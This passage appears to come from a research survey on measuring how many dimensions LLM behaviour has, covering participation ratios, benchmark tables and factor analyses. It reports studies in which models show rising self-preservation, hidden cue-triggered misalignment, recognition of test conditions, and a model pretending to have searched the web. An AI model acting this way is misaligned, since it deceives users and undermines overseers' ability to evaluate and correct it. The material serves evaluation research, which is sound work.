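The newer agents may also be more alike. The average correlation between two agents' results rose from 0.43 to 0.55, and adding one randomly chosen early agent to the later group raised the ratio in 86% of trials.

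### Is the ratio an upper bound?

Different estimators agree more on how benchmarks rank than on how many dimensions each has. For the four largest tables, the participation ratio gives the same order as the broken-stick rule, which keeps components larger than a random division of the variance would produce. Four benchmarks are a small test, though. Across a wider set of methods, the average rank correlation was 0.71. Using tetrachoric correlations, which account for pass/fail scoring, roughly halved the estimates but did not change the order.

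Sha and Zhao call the ratio an upper bound, but they also call it a lower bound when a table has too few models or rows. BigCodeBench's ratio of 28.9 would then be both an upper bound, because only eight components beat chance, and a lower bound, because the ratio is still rising as they add models.

Neither description is reliable. The Berkeley benchmark is an exception to the upper bound because its ratio is below its parallel analysis count, and the MMLU-Pro ratio of 6.8 did not limit the result for a different group of models. Sha and Zhao do say that the bound applies only to the models tested, so the ratio is useful for comparing benchmarks on similar models but not for setting an upper limit on the number of abilities.

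### The variety of tasks limits the dimension

A result from neuroscience shows how a narrow set of tasks can make a complex system look simple. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, proved that the variety of a task limits the dimension of the brain activity recorded during it. They tested the theory on monkeys reaching toward targets in eight directions. For one monkey, the calculation goes as follows:

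1. A reach lasts about 600 milliseconds, and the joint activity of the neurons takes about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. One reach therefore has room for about 4.8 distinct stretches of activity.
2. Reaches in similar directions produce similar activity. The directions must differ by about 1.82 radians (104 degrees) before the activity is appreciably different, so a full circle has room for about 3.5 distinct directions.
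3. Multiplying 4.8 by 3.5, and by a constant of 2/π that comes from the proof, gives a limit of about 10.5.
4. The participation ratio can't exceed this limit or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

The researchers recorded 109 neurons in this monkey and measured a ratio of 7.1. In a second monkey, they recorded 42 neurons and measured 4.6, with a limit of 8.6. When Gao and colleagues analyzed parts of the task and discarded a third to two thirds of the neurons, the dimension hardly changed. They predict that the dimension would stay below 10.5 even if they recorded all 500 million or so neurons in the motor cortex, provided the other neurons behave like the recorded ones. A more varied task would raise the limit, to an estimated 25 for reaches in three dimensions.

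The ratio of 7.1 from 109 neurons is about two thirds of what the task allows, so it does not by itself show that the motor cortex is simple. Only a ratio far below both the number of neurons and the task's limit would point to a further constraint in the brain itself. Surya Ganguli, one of the researchers, explains in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimension depends on both the complexity of the task and the way the brain encodes it.

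The same reasoning applies to within-model estimates. With a finite set of separate stimuli, the dimension can't exceed the number of stimuli. For example, a researcher might give a model 20 requests, each in ten wordings, and get nearly the same answer to all ten wordings of a request. The table has 200 rows, but its dimension can't be much above 20, however many features of the answers the researcher records. The researcher could test whether the prompts are limiting the estimate by adding new kinds of requests until it levels off.

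The theorem concerns how one system's activity changes as its task changes, so it doesn't apply directly to tables of models' test results. But between-model estimates have a similar limit, because tests that all rank models the same way will give one dimension even if the models differ in many other respects.

### Number of models, model size and training time

"Scale" can mean the number of models in a table, the size of each model or the length of its training. The effect of the number of models is the easiest to isolate, because researchers can discard models at random and keep the tasks the same. Sha and Zhao cut several tables down to 300 tasks and 50 models. Chun and colleagues' rule predicts the results well:

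| Benchmark | Ratio for full table | Ratio for 300 tasks and 50 models | Predicted from sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 19.7 | 19.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All six benchmarks in this test stayed in the same order. As the rule implies, the ratio falls most for broad benchmarks when the sample is small. BigCodeBench's ratio falls to 7 with only ten models. Sha and Zhao fitted a curve to the results for different numbers of models and estimate that BigCodeBench's ratio would level off at about 35 with more models.

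Model size had little effect in the closest thing to a controlled comparison. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) used the same prompts on smaller and larger models from the same family: Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen (14 and 72 billion) and Gemma (9 and 27 billion). For the internal directions most closely tied to predicting the next token, the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a model effectively uses, was between 2.9 and 7.2 across eight models. It did not consistently increase with size, even though larger models have more internal directions available.

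These estimates describe internal states within each model, not visible behavior. Using the same prompts makes the comparison fair but may hide a difference between models. If the prompts allow only a few dimensions, a small model and a large one could both reach that limit, and only a more varied set of prompts would reveal the difference.

In another within-model study, the number of factors did seem to depend on model size. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate themselves on several aspects of competence and emotion, then ran a separate factor analysis for each model. Most models' ratings had two factors, one for competence and one for emotion, but those of some smaller models had only one. The pattern isn't consistent, since the ratings of GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model also had one factor. The models also differ in much more than size.

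In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) reports that between-model estimates of dimension fall as models grow. Amin collected five benchmark scores for 63 models and found a participation ratio of 1.38 for a group of 26 mostly smaller models, 1.22 for 27 larger ones, and 1.15 for three of the most advanced. The last figure is weak evidence, because three models can differ in at most two directions, and even five unrelated scores would give a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1.7 for three models.

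The comparison between the two larger groups has a different problem. Amin divided the models by size and by whether truthfulness fell or rose as reasoning improved from one model size to the next, so the grouping depends on the same relationships between scores that the ratio summarizes.

Amin's more informative result comes from Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of text. Scores for reasoning and truthfulness correlated at −0.989, so larger models reasoned better and gave less truthful answers. Among the 27 larger models from many families, the correlation was +0.71. For these two scores, the correlations give a ratio of 1.01 for Pythia and 1.33 for the larger models. The dimension is therefore lower in the family where the scores trade off sharply than in the models where they tend to improve together.

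Comparing models by release date mixes all three kinds of scale. On four older tests, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later models. The paper interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialized. But with four models, the first component would explain roughly 60–70% of the variance even if the four tests were unrelated.

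The same paper reports that dimension rises from 1.3 to 1.9 when GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, is added to the four older tests and newer models are added to the sample. The figure of 1.9 can't describe the paper's final table of 19 models, where the ratio is only about 1.2. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in a much larger group of models, so the evidence that the general dimension is splitting is weak.

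The best way to study training time is to measure one model repeatedly as it learns, as Golowich and colleagues did with OLMo-1b for a within-model estimate. Pythia includes versions of each model from many points in training, so researchers could vary size and training time separately while keeping the data and tests the same. But there are only eight sizes to compare at each point, so a between-model estimate could not exceed seven.

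## What can the number mislead about?

Even an accurate estimate of dimension describes only the variation in one behavior matrix. A reader may wrongly conclude from a low number that a few tests are enough, that rare behaviors are unimportant, that a model can't do what nobody has seen it do, or that each factor has a single cause.

### Few dimensions and few tests

A model's scores on a handful of ability benchmarks predict its scores on others well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release and five of the model's own scores. The median error on the remaining scores was 4.83 points. In a separate check, their predictions ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly, with a five-point margin for near-ties.

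A median gives little information about the largest errors. If the predictions were worthless for 5 of the 133 benchmarks, the median would hardly change. Those five could be the ones an evaluator most needs, because a test that measures something unusual is hard to predict from other tests.

A small set of tests can also miss small differences between models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examined small sets of questions chosen to stand in for whole benchmarks. These sets worked almost as well on new questions of the same kind, but they could reliably rank two models only if the models were far apart in performance.

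In safety testing, the exception can matter more than the average. Self-preservation was nearly unrelated to Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor, and a study that changed models deliberately found something similar. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models toward each of 24 traits in turn and measured how the other traits changed. Their analysis of 19 of the traits gave three factors, and self-preservation had an average loading of at most 0.07 in size on any of them. A loading of 0.07 corresponds to 0.5% of a trait's variance. (The average could hide larger loadings with opposite signs in individual models.)

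Self-preservation was nevertheless the concerning trait that increased most often when the researchers trained models to show harmless traits. For example, it rose sharply in models trained to claim that they are sentient. An evaluator who tracked only the three factors could have missed these increases.

### Rare behaviors

The variance of a behavior depends on how often it occurs and doesn't measure how much harm it does. Ranking directions by variance still makes sense for describing typical behavior, because the leading components reproduce the table with the least error. These components can also matter in practice, as Lu and colleagues' experiments with the assistant direction showed.

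Suppose researchers check each response for ten independent behaviors, each of which occurs half the time. Each column then has a variance of 0.25, and the participation ratio is 10. Now they add an independent behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses, with a variance of 0.000999:

(10 × 0.25 + 0.000999)² ÷ (10 × 0.25² + 0.000999²) = 10.008

The new behavior raises the effective rank by 0.026 and the ratio by only 0.008, whether it is a spelling mistake or help with building a weapon. A model that writes a million responses a day would show the behavior about 1,000 times a day.

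Rescaling every column to equal variance raises the ratio to 11 and gives the rare behavior full weight, but it also magnifies the noise in that behavior's column. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of the responses that don't show the behavior, there will be about ten false cases for every real one. These mistakes barely affect the ratio in the original table, but after rescaling, a column whose flags are mostly mistakes counts as much as any other. Rescaling may also be impossible, because a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no real cases, and a column of zeros has no variance to rescale.

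It is better to estimate the probability of a rare behavior separately. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for individual prompts. The researchers alter a model so that it produces harmful outputs more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. An output that is 100 times as likely from the altered version as from the original counts as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output.

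Variance can also be a poor guide to the importance of internal states. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a model trained to classify two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The model used both in the same way to produce its output, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in its internal states and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the leading components showed clear groups for the easy feature and no clear sign of the hard one.

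Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a similar mismatch in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model descriptions of 406 fictional characters and looked for internal directions that predicted the characters' Big Five personality scores. These trait directions were almost at right angles to the directions with the most variance. Pushing the model along some of the trait directions reliably changed whether it chose extraverted or introverted statements to describe itself, but pushing it along the high-variance directions did not.

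### Behavior that the prompts don't reach

A behavior that never appears in the data adds nothing to the spectrum. Its absence is most informative when the prompts closely match real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. They compared the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior with the rates after release. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

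OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If researchers see no cases in *n* independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper limit), or three failures per million after a million clean conversations.

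The test setting can also change the behavior. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Conventional tests look even less like real use. GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A behavior matrix from such tests may partly describe how a model acts when it recognizes a test.

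Researchers can sometimes forecast failures they haven't yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start by estimating the probability that each query in a small sample produces the behavior. They then use the ten highest probabilities to estimate how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases. In their formula, the logarithm of the maximum shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

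| Queries | Highest probability | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | −1.78 |

The first two rows of this invented example set the factor at two thirds, and the other two rows follow from it. When Jones and colleagues used 900 real queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries will be of the same kind as the sample.

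That assumption matters because the probability of a behavior depends on the prompts as well as the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models would produce extremely long responses, and tested ten of them for extreme repetition. They broke each rare event into more common steps. For example, if 10% of responses exceed a first threshold, and 10% of those exceed a higher one, the probability of exceeding both is 1%. The researchers caution against reading the estimates as rates in real use, because the estimates varied substantially when the prompts came from a different source.

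Sampling more prompts of the same kind may not reveal a behavior that depends on a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models that had received extra training on data with some harmful examples. One version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Other versions stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 25% when the instructions asked for answers in a code template.

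These models would look almost harmless in a table of answers to the standard questions, and no estimator could detect behavior that the table doesn't include. The researchers created the problem deliberately and describe their setup as artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cues are in released models.

### Factors and causes

A direction that researchers find through correlation sometimes acts as a cause, as in the steering experiments on emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar directions in separately trained models. If factors in test scores also acted as causes, developers could improve a whole group of behaviors by training one of them.

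If training changed behavior only through a factor, the loadings would predict the side effects. Suppose honesty loads 0.8 on the factor and cooperation loads 0.4. Raising honesty by one standard deviation would require raising the factor by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations, which would raise cooperation by 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 standard deviations.

Hunter and colleagues ran the most direct test, using four methods to strengthen each trait: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, supervised training on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Not every method suited every model. The same three factors appeared in all three models, with a congruence of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the best 5% of random data. One factor groups power-seeking with narcissism and flattery, another contrasts agreeableness with punitiveness, and the third combines honesty, cooperation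 and rule-based ethics.

The side effects of training were less orderly than these stable factors suggest, and they depended on the training method. The effects of supervised training on a model correlated at 0.71 with its effects on the other models, but at only 0.42 with the effects of reinforcement learning on the same model. Side effects were also often asymmetric. For example, training for spitefulness changed a model's reasoning style much more than training for reasoning style changed its spitefulness. Across pairs of traits, the effect on trait B of training for trait A correlated with the effect on A of training for B at only 0.18 under supervised training and 0.56 under reinforcement learning. The researchers ran each combination only once, but the supervised results were fairly consistent across models, so random variation can't explain most of the asymmetry.

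Some side effects of training were not what one would expect from the factors. Cooperation loads at 0.78 on the same factor as honesty, yet supervised training for cooperation raised punitiveness by 0.62 standard deviations and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Part of the increase in harmful compliance was probably unrelated to cooperation, because training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits also raised it, by 0.56 on average. The general pattern of changes also moved the model back toward its state before assistant training.

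This drift could also contribute to the factors. Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average change, but some training runs may still have drifted further than others. Traits that change with drift would then rise and fall together even without a more specific link between them.

Sycophancy can also correlate with broad misalignment without causing much of it. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models that became more sycophantic after harmful training also tended to become worse in other ways. But in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), training models specifically to be sycophantic raised measures of other misalignment by less than five percentage points.

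Training experiments also give mixed results. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. All four kinds of training improved its mathematics scores, but its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly with training in the same subject. Neither a single general ability nor completely separate abilities would predict both results.

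The training method also affects whether similar gains in mathematics come with broader improvement. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Those trained with reinforcement learning tended to improve in other areas as well, while those trained on worked examples often did not.

### What a report of an estimate should include

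The table below lists what readers need in order to interpret an estimate, with an invented study as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior matrix | 60 models by 40 behaviors; each entry is the share of 200 responses that show the behavior |
| Group of models | All released in 2026, from 12 developers; no two versions of the same model |
| Prompts | 50 requests per behavior in four wordings, taken from real conversations; no tool use |
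| Scaling | Column averages subtracted and variances made equal; two further behaviors left out because no model showed them |
| Estimator | Participation ratio of 4.0 |
| Null baseline | 24 for unrelated behaviors in a table of this shape |
| Uncertainty | 3.4 to 4.9 when leaving out one developer at a time |
| Test on held-out behaviors | Median error of 4 points on ten new behaviors; largest error of 31 points, on accepting shutdown |

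The baseline and the uncertainty show whether the estimate could be an accident of the sample. Sha and Zhao recommend similar checks and treat the participation ratio as a screening statistic rather than a count of abilities. Leaving out all of a developer's models is a stricter test than leaving out one model at a time.

The held-out behaviors should differ in kind from the original ones, since results can depend on the test format, as they did for Contreras. Researchers should also report the largest prediction error and which behavior it was for. In the invented study, a reader who saw only the median error of 4 points would not know that the four dimensions barely predict whether a model accepts shutdown.
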